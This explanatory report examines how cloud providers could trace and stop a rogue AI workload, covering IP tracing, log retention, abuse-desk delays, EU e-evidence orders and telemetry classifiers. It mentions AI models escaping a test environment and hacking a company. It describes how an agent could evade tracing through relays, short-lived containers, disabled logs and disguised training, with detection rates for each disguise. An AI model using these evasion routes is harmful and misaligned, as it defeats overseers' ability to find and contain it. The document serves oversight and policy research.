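# Can cloud providers identify and isolate a specific customer's AI workload?

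## What it means to identify and isolate a workload

A cloud provider is a company that owns computers and rents out their use over a network. Its customers range from a student who wants one machine for an afternoon to an AI company that wants tens of thousands of chips for months. Many never deal with a salesperson. They open an account, enter a means of payment and create machines through a web page or a program. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), still the standard description of the business, describes a pool of hardware that many customers share and that the provider reassigns among them as demand changes. The provider also meters use automatically, so it knows something about every customer. Because the hardware is pooled, a server that ran one customer's programs in the morning may be running another customer's that night.

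A workload is a set of programs and data that a customer runs on rented machines for one purpose, such as running an online shop, simulating the weather or answering questions with an AI model. Identifying a workload means picking it out from the many others in a provider's data centres. Isolating it means cutting it off from other systems, or stopping it, without doing the same to other workloads.

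Plans for AI emergencies depend on both identifying and isolating workloads. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, considers what should happen when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It calls for governments to improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources, and for developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. These plans assume that somebody can find and stop the machines running the system, and the companies that own the machines are the obvious candidates.

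Officials and policy analysts who have rehearsed an AI crisis doubt that the United States could identify and isolate the systems involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played a president's security advisers while uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's networks. The players wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down, but said that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. They expected the government to depend on information from the owners of the affected networks. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says that even in ordinary times no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what runs on them.

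A provider that can't identify the machines running a workload may have to disrupt other customers to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes shutting down specific clusters or whole cloud regions, which serve many customers unconnected to the incident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope and concedes in a footnote that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary. The problem is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known case.

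### The layers of a rented machine

The example used throughout is GLM-5.2, a language model with about 743 billion parameters that its developer, Z.ai, lets anyone download. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* explains how to run a compressed version on a single machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving such models. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up roughly 743 of the chips' 1,128 gigabytes of memory, leaving the rest for the conversations in progress. The command that starts it specifies a container image (a ready-made bundle of software), the model files to load, the network port to listen on, and any name the customer chooses for the model.

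Eight chips are enough for much stronger models too. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it barely fits on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out eight B300s as one unit, and its *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* describes clusters that scale to tens of thousands of chips. So finding one capable AI system may mean finding one machine among thousands of identical ones.

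The lowest layer is the building, with its power supply, cooling and network lines. The building houses the hosts, which are physical servers. On most hosts, the provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides a host into separate virtual machines and assigns hardware to each. An instance is one rented machine, virtual or physical. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as the H200 GPU. A customer who rents all eight GPUs in a server usually has that server to itself.

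AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that customers' programs run on a server's main board, while separate cards in the same case handle the server's networking, storage and management. AWS sends commands to those cards through its control plane, the systems it uses to create, change, bill for and delete resources. This separation matters in an emergency because it lets AWS start, stop or disconnect an instance without relying on any software that runs in it.

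The account, or tenant, is the billing and access identity under which a customer rents resources. The provider's control plane links every instance to an account. The operator is whoever actually controls the workload, who may be the account holder, an employee, a thief with the account's password, or an AI agent that holds the credentials. The provider has no record that reliably identifies the operator.

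### Five kinds of service

How much of this stack the provider runs, and so how much it learns, depends on what it sells.

| Service | What the provider runs | What it can ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Building, power, network and server firmware, but no hypervisor | Account, hours rented, traffic volumes and addresses, power draw |
| Virtual machines | The same, plus the hypervisor | The same, plus the processor time and memory that each machine takes up |
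| Containers and short-lived sandboxes | The same, plus the software that starts and removes containers, and often the operating system | The same, plus the container image that the customer asks for and often the launch command |
| Managed training | The set-up, repair and scheduling of a whole cluster | The job's description, where its data and results lie, when it fails and restarts |
| Hosted model | Everything, including the model | Every prompt and answer, and the key that came with it |

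With bare metal, the customer gets the whole server, with no hypervisor underneath. The provider can no longer see inside the server, but it still has control over the machine, because on AWS the separate cards carry all of the machine's network traffic. If a customer serves GLM-5.2 this way, the provider sees a machine that draws a good deal of power and exchanges data with certain addresses.

A virtual machine should be easier to inspect, since a hypervisor can in principle read the memory of every machine it manages. Whether the provider's staff can use that access depends on the design. AWS built its hypervisor without a login or a command line, and it tells customers in *Isolate data from your own operators* that no AWS system or person can log in to these hosts or read an instance's memory. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that an outside security firm reviewed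 the design in 2023 and confirmed the claims. An AWS engineer who suspects that an instance is serving GLM-5.2 for a harmful purpose therefore cannot read its memory to check. Other providers may have built their systems differently. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep memory unreadable to the provider's own software, and it lets customers verify that this protection is in place.

Containers reveal more to the provider, but only because of how customers happen to order them. If a customer submits the launch command for GLM-5.2 to a managed container service, the model's public name passes through the control plane in plain text. The customer can remove that clue by copying the files into a private bundle under another name. Short-lived sandboxes are containers or small virtual machines that exist for seconds to hours, so the record of the order may be all that remains by the time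 anyone asks about one.

In managed training, the customer submits a job, such as adapting GLM-5.2 to legal documents, and the provider keeps the cluster running. AWS also offers its eight-GPU machines this way, so the provider may have sparse or fairly detailed records of a workload on the same hardware, depending on which product the customer chose.

With a hosted model, the customer doesn't rent an instance but instead sends requests to a model that the provider runs. Each request contains a key, the name of the model, the text of the conversation and sometimes a limit on the length of the answer. The provider knows which model is running and can usually read what it is asked to do. But the program that sends the requests, keeps the agent's notes and acts on the answers may run on a laptop or a competitor's servers, where the provider can't observe it.

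The idea of using providers as a checkpoint for AI owes much to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, who left hosted models out of their scope and concentrated on rented hardware. They argued that every provider holds at least billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. From these it can probably infer whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one (inference), and how much computation the job has consumed. Finer facts, such as what data a model learned from, require the customer's code and data. The amount of computation follows from a simple product, which, under a proposal in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the provider would calculate for each customer and report to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors:

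operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Eight chips, each with a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 10²¹ operations in a day if they run at 30 per cent of that peak. The total is the same whether they were answering questions or training a new model, and whether the person using them was a teacher or a criminal.

### Five questions in one request

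A request to find a particular AI system and stop it contains five questions:

1. Which account rents the machine?
2. What kind of computation does the machine run?
3. Is it this AI system?
4. Where else does the system run, and who controls it?
5. Can the provider stop it without losing evidence or harming other customers?

A provider that can identify a customer may be unable to identify the customer's workload, though people often treat the two as the same question. Suppose a bank reports that a machine at a certain internet address attacked it at three in the morning. The provider looks up which instance held the address at that hour and finds the account of a design studio that rents eight GPUs. This shows who pays for the instance but not what it was running, because the invoice would look the same whether the studio was rendering video or serving a language model.

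Suppose instead that the provider studies the machine's power draw and traffic and concludes that it is serving a large language model. A customer could deceive the provider even about this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes among its adversaries a cloud customer who disguises training as another kind of work. Even if the conclusion is right, the provider may still not know which model is running, because many models fit on eight GPUs and a reading typical of GLM-5.2 may be just as typical of a similar model from another developer.

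If the studio cooperates, an investigator can compare the files on the machine with the published ones and confirm that they are GLM-5.2. This identifies the model, but other customers may be running the same model for harmless purposes. The AI system that attacked the bank is the model together with its instructions, tools, credentials and record of what it has done so far. If the investigator also finds those on the machine, the system is fully identified, but only on that machine. Copies may be running at two other providers, under accounts with no visible link to the studio. The studio itself may be a victim whose password somebody stole.

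In the last case, the three providers have pooled their records, found every copy and traced them all to one person. One copy shares its instance with a service that the studio's own clients depend on, and the only log of the attack is in that instance's memory. Deleting the instance would destroy the log and shut down the clients' service, but waiting may let the attack continue.

An investigation does not have to go through the questions in order. A provider can shut down the studio's machines within minutes without ever learning what ran on them, but it risks stopping the wrong customer. With a hosted model, the provider already knows which model is running but may not know who is using the key.

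### Degrees of isolation

"Stopping" a workload can mean several actions, which differ in how much they destroy and whom they affect. Throttling reduces a workload's resources, such as requests per minute, bandwidth or chips, so it continues more slowly. Network isolation blocks an instance's traffic but leaves its programs running and their memory intact. Suspension halts the programs but preserves the instance's disks, and in some designs its memory, so the work can resume. Termination deletes the instance, along with anything stored only in its memory or on its temporary disks, and returns its hardware to the pool. Account closure ends the customer's right to rent anything, so it affects every workload under the account, including harmless ones.

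For GLM-5.2 on eight rented GPUs, network isolation seems a natural first step because it stops the model from reaching the bank, though the model can keep computing. Network isolation does nothing about passwords the system has already copied elsewhere, so responders prefer quarantine, which cuts a workload off from both its networks and its credentials and preserves its state for examination. Salesforce sells a similar product for companies that run AI agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs.

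When a customer uses a hosted model, the provider has no customer instance to disconnect or suspend. It can slow or refuse the customer's requests, or cancel the API key. The program that sent the requests keeps running wherever it is, and if it has a key to another provider's model, it can switch to that model.

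## Tracing traffic to a customer account, and how long the records last

The victim of an attack from rented machines is often the one who discovers it, by finding an unfamiliar internet address in a log. To identify the customer behind the address, the victim has to find out which company holds it and persuade that company's staff to look up who was using it at the time. The staff can usually do this if the complaint is precise and the records still exist.

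### From a complaint to an account

Every internet connection carries a source address and a source port, a number that distinguishes the connections open at one address. The bank in the earlier example should report both, along with its own address and the exact time and time zone. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out physical servers, asks complainants for addresses, ports, timestamps and, where possible, log extracts. In 2025, it turned down 1,718 of the 8,265 notices it received, about one in five, because they contained too little information to identify the content or service.

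The next step is to find who holds the address. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, and the whois lookup tool returns its name and usually an email address for complaints. This only partly narrows the search, because Amazon's main network alone routed about 221 million addresses in the second quarter of 2026, according to Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)*.

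Complainants also often contact the wrong company. Worldstream rejected 2,293 notices, more than a quarter of the total, because they concerned something outside its network. Blocks of addresses can move between networks. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied a Dutch hosting company and found that 43 per cent of its announcements of address blocks to the rest of the internet lasted less than six months. That company had a reputation for tolerating abuse, but the figures for three reputable Dutch hosts were higher, at 47 to 81 per cent. The network responsible for an address today may therefore not be the one that used it at the time of the attack.

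The complaint then goes to the provider's abuse desk, the staff who handle reports of misuse, but it may not reach them. *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018), by the malware-tracking project abuse.ch, describes the problems the project had when it tried to notify hosts automatically. Mailboxes were full or didn't exist, support systems accepted mail only from customers, and some spam filters blocked the reports because they contained the malicious links being reported. Abuse desks may also receive a great many complaints. *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, a transcription of figures from Europe's largest hosting company, lists 3.3 million reports between 17 February and 31 December 2024, or about 10,000 a day.

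Whoever reads the complaint needs to know which instance held the address at the reported time. Providers reassign addresses as customers create and delete machines, so a list of current holders is no use for a past attack. Bijmans and colleagues ran into this problem with a database that Dutch investigators had copied from the hosting company in a 2020 raid. The company's table of address assignments held only current ones, because the system deleted each row when the assignment ended. The researchers rebuilt the history from a log of nearly half a million changes to the company's devices. Where that failed, they used a table of customers' packages, which gave no end dates for the addresses.

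They used this method to link 99.7 per cent of the reports that contained one of the company's addresses to a client. That is encouraging, since the company had not designed its records for tracing. But its customers rented servers on contracts of, for example, a month, so addresses passed between customers much less often than they do in a cloud where machines run for only minutes. The researchers also had no outside record to check the matches against.

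The last step, from the instance to the account, is the easiest, because the provider's control plane links the two.

### When one address stands for many machines

IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of internet address, are scarce, so companies put many machines behind a gateway that sends all their traffic from one public address. This is called network address translation. The gateway assigns each connection its own port and records which machine opened it, so that replies reach the right machine. In a cloud, such a gateway often serves a single customer, in which case the bank's complaint leads to the right account but not to a particular instance.

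Some services for short-lived programs share a gateway among customers, which makes the port important for identifying the customer. Suppose 400 customers were using one gateway when the attack happened. The staff can find the one who had that port open to the bank if the bank recorded the port and the provider kept the gateway's table of connections. Without both records, they can only narrow the search to those 400 customers.

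Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how much traffic comes from addresses that large numbers of people share. They used hourly request counts from one of the largest content delivery networks for a week in July 2025. Their method relies on the fact that the combined internet use of hundreds of households rises and falls smoothly over the day, while a single household's use is erratic. They broke each address's traffic down into sine waves and counted the address as massively shared if the strongest wave had a period of 24 hours and the three strongest together reproduced the traffic closely (an R² above 0.7). To test the threshold, they combined traffic from ordinary home connections, which passed consistently once about 75 subscribers were included.

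By this measure, less than 2 per cent of active addresses carried more than 40 per cent of the traffic. Most of the shared traffic came from ordinary internet providers, but 14 per cent came from cloud providers, largely through proxy services. Hsu and colleagues' method depends on people sleeping at night. It would miss a gateway in front of several hundred AI agents that work around the clock, because their traffic would have no daily rhythm. The 14 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often AI workloads share addresses.

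Proxies and other relays forward other people's traffic under their own address, so a trace correctly identifies the account that rents the relay but not where the traffic started. If GLM-5.2 runs on eight GPUs at one provider and its agent program reaches the bank through a relay at another, the bank's complaint leads to a cheap machine with no accelerator. The investigator must then start again with whoever runs the relay. That may be a company with thousands of users, or a business that doesn't know someone has broken into its server. The trace can continue only if someone recorded which incoming connection led to which outgoing one.

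Content delivery networks hide the address of a customer's own server, known as the origin. They keep copies of the customer's web pages on servers close to readers, and fetch whatever they don't have from the origin. Someone who looks up the website's address finds the delivery network's address instead. These networks use relays called reverse proxies, and *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) notes that the address of a server behind a reverse proxy is not visible from outside.

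The delivery network knows the origin's address and can pass a complaint on, but the origin's host may ignore it. The company that Bijmans and colleagues studied received more than 30,000 reports through Cloudflare, a large delivery network, and the researchers could link only 1,247 of these to a notice to a client. The company's staff had a mail folder named "Ignore - Cloudflare". Blocking the site at the delivery network doesn't remove the content from the origin, as Akamai (2026) warns in its transparency report. If the site offers access to a language model, the GPUs keep running, and anyone who knows the origin's address can still use the model.

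### A 90-second container and a five-minute clock error

Reused addresses are most troublesome when the machines are short-lived. Suppose the attack on the bank came from a container that existed for 90 seconds and had its own public address. The provider's records for that address, on an accurate clock, are these:

| Time (UTC) | Customer holding the address |
|---|---|
| 02:40:00 to 03:00:30 | An online bookshop |
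| 03:02:10 to 03:03:40 | The customer whose container attacked the bank |
| 03:05:30 to 03:41:00 | A university running a weather model |

The attack happened at 03:02:55, but the bank's clock runs five minutes fast, so its log records the attack at 03:07:55. The provider looks up that time and finds the university. If the clock had been five minutes slow, the provider would have found the bookshop. The provider's records are correct in both cases, and it can't tell from the result that there was a mistake.

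If a machine holds an address from time *s* to time *e* and the attack takes place at time *t*, a clock error of *d* leads to the right customer only when

*s* ≤ *t* + *d* ≤ *e*

Here the attack came halfway through the container's life, so the trace works only if the bank's clock is within 45 seconds of the correct time. A five-minute error would rarely matter for a server that keeps its address for a month.

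A careful provider could search five minutes on either side of the reported time, but here the search would return both the attacker and the university. To choose between them, the provider would need a record of which one had connected to the bank, and from which port. The bank can help by checking its clock against a reliable time service and reporting the difference, provided nobody has reset the clock since the attack. Leaving an address idle before reusing it would also help. If the provider had waited ten minutes after the container ended, the lookup would have returned no customer, and the staff would have had reason to question the reported time.

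Domain names can mislead people in a similar way. *Survey on Security Issues in Cloud Computing and Associated Mitigation Techniques* (2012) describes how a name can still point to an address for a while after the address passes to a new customer, because computers store old lookups. Someone who investigates a malicious website by its name may therefore trace it to the new customer.

### Which logs exist, and for how long

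If the provider names the right account, the customer may be able to say more about what happened, because cloud companies give customers logs of activity in their accounts. By default, the three largest providers record when someone creates, changes or deletes a machine, but they leave it to the customer to record most of what people do with the data inside.

| Provider | On by default | How long kept | Customer must switch on | How long kept |
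|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, such as creating or deleting an instance | 90 days | Data events | As long as the customer stores them |
| Microsoft Azure | Activity log, mainly of creations, changes and deletions | 90 days | Resource logs, such as reading a secret from a key vault | Depends on where the customer sends them |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied logs | 400 days for Admin Activity, 30 days for most others | Data Access logs, except for the BigQuery database, where they are already on | 30 days unless the customer extends it |

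The AWS entries come from AWS's guidance on data events and its *Working with CloudTrail event history*, which describes a record that customers can search but not alter. Microsoft gives the 90-day limit in its documentation for the Chinese edition of Azure, and its *Diagnostic settings and resource logs* confirms that Azure collects no resource logs until the customer chooses a destination. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists the types of log. Google's retention periods come from *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps*, a guide by the software vendor Binadox. The guide adds that customers can extend the 30-day period to as much as ten years.

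From the default logs alone, a customer could learn that someone using a certain login created an eight-GPU instance at 1:10 and deleted it at 4:30. On Azure, the customer would not learn that the same person had read a password from the company's key vault in between. The default logs also don't list the machine's network connections. To see those, the customer needs separate flow logs, which record which addresses exchanged traffic and when, and must have switched them on before the attack. An operator who wants to leave few traces can keep the optional logs off.

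Default logs can also arrive too late for a quick response. Microsoft says activity log entries usually appear 3 to 20 minutes after the event, so a container that runs for 90 seconds will usually have stopped before its entry appears.

Providers keep other records for their own use, including address assignments, invoices, network traffic measurements and the state of each physical host. Tracing an outside complaint to a customer depends mainly on these records, and providers mostly don't publish how long they keep them. A 90-day limit on a customer's activity log therefore doesn't establish how long the provider can trace an address, which might be only a week or might be years. Invoices probably last longest, since companies need them for tax and accounting, but an invoice for GPU hours may not include each machine's address. A provider that kept its invoices but discarded its address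 assignments could list everyone who rented GPUs on the night of the attack but couldn't identify which of them attacked the bank.

### What remains when the machine is gone

Deleting a short-lived, or ephemeral, instance does not delete the provider's record of creating it. The control plane should still have the account, the start and end times, the machine type and, for a managed container, the image name. The billing system has the charge. Disks and other storage that the customer rented separately may also remain if nobody deleted them.

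As with any termination, the running programs and the contents of memory and temporary disks are lost unless somebody captures them first. For an AI agent, the lost data could include its notes and the passwords it had collected. An investigator who arrives afterwards can establish that a container with a certain image name ran for 90 seconds under a certain account, but probably can't establish what it did unless the program sent its logs elsewhere.

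Whether the provider has a record of a container's creation depends on who started it. If the customer ordered the container from a managed service, the provider started it and has a record of the order. But a customer can rent one virtual machine for a month and use their own software to start thousands of 90-second containers inside it. The provider's control plane then records the machine but not the containers. This makes the account easier to trace, because the address stays with one customer all month and a five-minute clock error doesn't matter. But only the customer's own records, if there are any, can identify the container.

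### How quickly abuse desks respond

A provider that keeps good records may still take days to consult them. In 2018, abuse.ch sent 38,924 automated reports about websites that distributed malware to more than 600 hosting companies. On average, the content went offline three days and two hours after the report. Only 104 companies averaged under six hours, and 13 under one hour. These figures exclude sites that were still online, some of which had been up for more than three months, so the true average was longer.

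More recent figures come mostly from the companies themselves. Worldstream reports that it took a median of 48 hours to act on a notice in 2025. It acted on 23 per cent of its 1,525 notices about network abuse, which covers attacks, scanning and malware. Akamai gives an average of five days for the first half of 2025. SIDN's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) gives an average of 20 hours for taking down phishing, malware and similar activity on Dutch .nl domains. SIDN runs the .nl registry and can make a domain unreachable if the host or registrant fails to act, which may explain the shorter time.

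Many providers take no action that a complainant can see. *ReDence* (2026), a study of a system for detecting online scams, reported 4,042 malicious websites to their hosts and to browser-protection services. Of 71 providers, 27 did not reply during the observation period and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 sites. Providers that did not reply may still have acted, and some of the remaining sites may have gone offline for other reasons.

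In one company's database, Bijmans and colleagues could link only 2.6 per cent of 1.3 million complaints over nine years to a notice to the client concerned. Excluding copyright complaints, the share was 9.7 per cent. It was 11 per cent for botnet control servers and denial-of-service attacks, with a median wait of 27.5 hours, and 8.6 per cent for malware, phishing and password guessing, with a median wait of nearly 68 hours. The company was known for tolerating abuse, so it presumably did worse than most.

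The company's response depended heavily on who complained. When Spamhaus, whose blocklists could stop the company's customers from sending email, reported a botnet server, staff notified the client 84 per cent of the time. They rarely acted on automatic reports from Fail2Ban, a program that many small websites use to block people who guess passwords. A bank with lawyers would probably fare better than a small website owner, even if both reported the same machine. A telephone call may also help. Staff had noticed one email nine hours late, so an employee told the complainant to ring in urgent cases.

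Hosting companies have little commercial reason to respond quickly to notices. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports interviews with 24 people who work at hosts and web agencies about warnings of security flaws, which are a different kind of notice. It found that most hosts could be reached, and it attributed their weak response to a mismatch between researchers' goals and the hosts' business.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how quickly a provider could trace an AI system. They mostly measure the time until a website is taken down or a customer receives a warning. A website stays at its address until staff act, but a container that attacked for 90 seconds leaves nothing to take down. Looking up the account might take a few minutes once somebody starts, so much of the delay may be time that reports spend in a queue. If a government called about an acknowledged emergency, a large provider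 would surely move faster than its abuse desk normally does, though the published figures don't show how much faster.

Akamai's system automatically forwards many complaints to the customer and asks them to act, and Worldstream may give the customer time to fix the problem. This is reasonable when the customer is a victim or has made a mistake, but if the operator is an AI agent that can read the account's email, forwarding the complaint alerts it that somebody has noticed its activity.

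### Orders to preserve and produce records

An abuse desk may stop the traffic without telling the bank who the customer is. To learn the customer's identity, investigators will usually need a legal order. A preservation order requires a provider to keep certain data, and a production order requires it to hand data over. The distinction matters because investigators can often specify which data they want kept long before they can justify seeing it.

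Providers already answer some orders for information faster than they handle complaints. Worldstream answered 175 such orders in 2025, in a median of 24 hours. Gandi, a French company that sells domain names and hosting, reports a median of 7.7 hours for 166 requests between February 2024 and February 2025 in its *Digital Service Act* transparency report. All but one of Worldstream's orders came from authorities in its own country, the Netherlands. Attacks cross borders much more readily than these orders did, and an investigator abroad traditionally had to go through the government of the provider's country.

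The European Union has now introduced a quicker route. It consists of a Regulation, which creates the orders, and a Directive, which requires providers offering services in the EU to designate someone to receive them (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026). The framework applies only to criminal proceedings. It covers cloud and hosting companies, among others (it-daily, *Data Disclosure*). According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, it has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026.

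A provider has ten days to comply with a production order, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order lasts 60 days, and the authorities can extend it by 30. The provider must act on it immediately, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The orders can cover the customer's identity, internet addresses, traffic records and content. Bird & Bird's *e-Evidence Regulation* says that authorities in the provider's own country have little or no part in the process. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today*.

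The law began to apply before many governments were ready. In March 2026, the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the Directive (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). On the day the Regulation took effect, the law firm Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. A German prosecutor may therefore be entitled to an answer from a Dutch host within eight hours but still have trouble getting it.

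Bird & Bird points out that the orders also cover only data the provider already holds when it receives them. If a shared gateway never recorded which customer used which port, no order can recover that information. If the provider deletes its address assignments after two weeks, an order that arrives in the third week cannot obtain them.

Relays make tracing slower. Suppose the attack on the bank passed through relays at two providers and began at a third, all within the EU. The prosecutor can't send a preservation order to the second provider until the first has revealed the second's involvement, and can't send one to the third until the second has done the same. If each production order takes ten days, the third provider's answer arrives a month after the attack, when many of the logs that Google Cloud keeps for 30 days by default will have expired. The whole chain takes a day if each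 order takes eight hours.

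## Telling what kind of computation a customer runs

In the earlier example, an address lookup led the bank's provider to a design studio that rents eight GPUs. Before disconnecting the studio, the provider wants to know whether those GPUs were rendering video or running a language model. Its staff may be unable to read the studio's files, but they have telemetry, the measurements a provider collects about its own machines, such as power draw, chip utilisation and network volume. Workload classification means inferring the kind of computation from telemetry without reading the customer's programs or data. Researchers usually sort jobs into three classes: training, inference (running a finished model) and everything else.

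Most of this research is about detecting training, because proposals to regulate AI have mostly concerned how much computation a developer uses to train a model. But an AI system that attacks a bank is running inference. A method that distinguishes between kinds of computation can also help find such a system, but most of the published accuracy figures are for training.

### What providers already measure

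Heim and colleagues based their case for workload classification partly on six interviews with commercial providers, large and small. The table summarises their findings.

| Measurement | Does the provider have it? | Main obstacle to using it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Very few, since customers can hardly alter it |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Customers can reshape a job to change it, probably at a cost in speed |
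| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | The same |
| The customer's code, data and settings | No | Providers avoid inspecting it, by design |

Billing records alone can rule out many workloads. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips for about three months, so a customer who rented eight GPUs for a week cannot have done it. But the records don't show whether the studio was serving a language model or rendering video.

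The next two rows of the table help to separate these possibilities. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to keep its chips steadily busy and to produce regular traffic between machines, with little traffic to the internet. A machine that serves a chatbot would usually exchange data with the outside world all day. They cited classifiers that recognised AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But they doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested that providers also ask large customers to declare what they are running, and investigate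 further when the telemetry is ambiguous.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 monitoring and control mechanisms for readiness. It rated billing records as ready to use, but workload classification as ready only where customers cooperate, because nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs. Two studies published later in 2026 tested it against disguised jobs.

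### How training differs from inference

When a language model processes text, the data passes through its layers in what engineers call a forward pass. Inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors, and then an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so for the same amount of text

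computation for training ÷ computation for inference ≈ (1 + 2) ÷ 1 = 3

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove this difference. An operator can spread the energy use over time or do less training, but cannot skip the backward pass and still train in the usual way. The argument seems right, but a provider can apply the ratio directly only if it knows how much text the job processed, and it usually doesn't. An inference service that handles three times as much text as a training job would use about as much energy.

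Other simple measures also overlap between training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. For 101 of them, the figure fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to examine how the readings change over time.

During training, a single chip draws less current in the optimizer update than in the forward and backward passes. Those passes keep the arithmetic units busy, while the update spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this brief dip made training stand out more than anything else did. Inference has two phases. Reading a prompt is heavy on arithmetic, like most of training, while generating the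 answer depends mainly on memory speed.

Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall across the whole cluster, roughly once a second. The chips usually work on different examples at the same time, then exchange the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, before any of them begins the next step. Power rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate. Serving a model doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests join and leave the queue at every step.

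Exchanging gradients also requires far more traffic than sending text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to prevent large training runs. Groups of, say, 128 chips could communicate freely among themselves, but their links to the outside would be fast enough only for text. A group could then serve a model to the public but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. The limit would not stop a harmful system that only needs to run inference.

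### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari wanted to find out how much a provider could learn from the cheapest telemetry available. They used NVML, the Nvidia Management Library, a software interface that lets administrators read the sensors built into Nvidia's chips. Once a second, they recorded nine values:

- how busy the GPU and its memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
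- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the computer

Reading these values doesn't measurably slow a job, and it exposes none of the customer's code or data.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, how much a reading varied and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled windows from runs that were not in its training data.

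The classifier gave the right label 98.2 per cent of the time. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, provided it had learned from a variety of chips. After learning from eight GPU models, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth, but its accuracy on a different model could drop below 50 per cent if it had learned from only one.

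The researchers then spent five rounds alternately disguising training jobs and improving the classifier. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs did badly against most disguises and detected nothing against one. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Disguises that a provider has never seen should concern it more, so Rahman and Tajdari also left each of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing one. The average detection rate was 92.2 per cent, or 95.2 per cent excluding the two families whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. The rate was below 90 per cent for five families, and 42.6 per cent for the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for unseen disguises as 98.2 per cent, but that figure is the overall accuracy.

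Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or more. All the weak results came from small jobs on one chip, so the findings are more reassuring about detecting large training runs than about detecting those jobs.

More detailed counters can give information about the model itself. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for finding out why code is slow. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) estimates whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims, and tests this with claims a quarter above and below the true size. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the measurements add 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job takes 13 to 54 minutes. A provider might use this for an occasional check with the customer's consent, but not for continuous monitoring. The size of a model also doesn't establish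 which model it is.

### Measuring the current from outside

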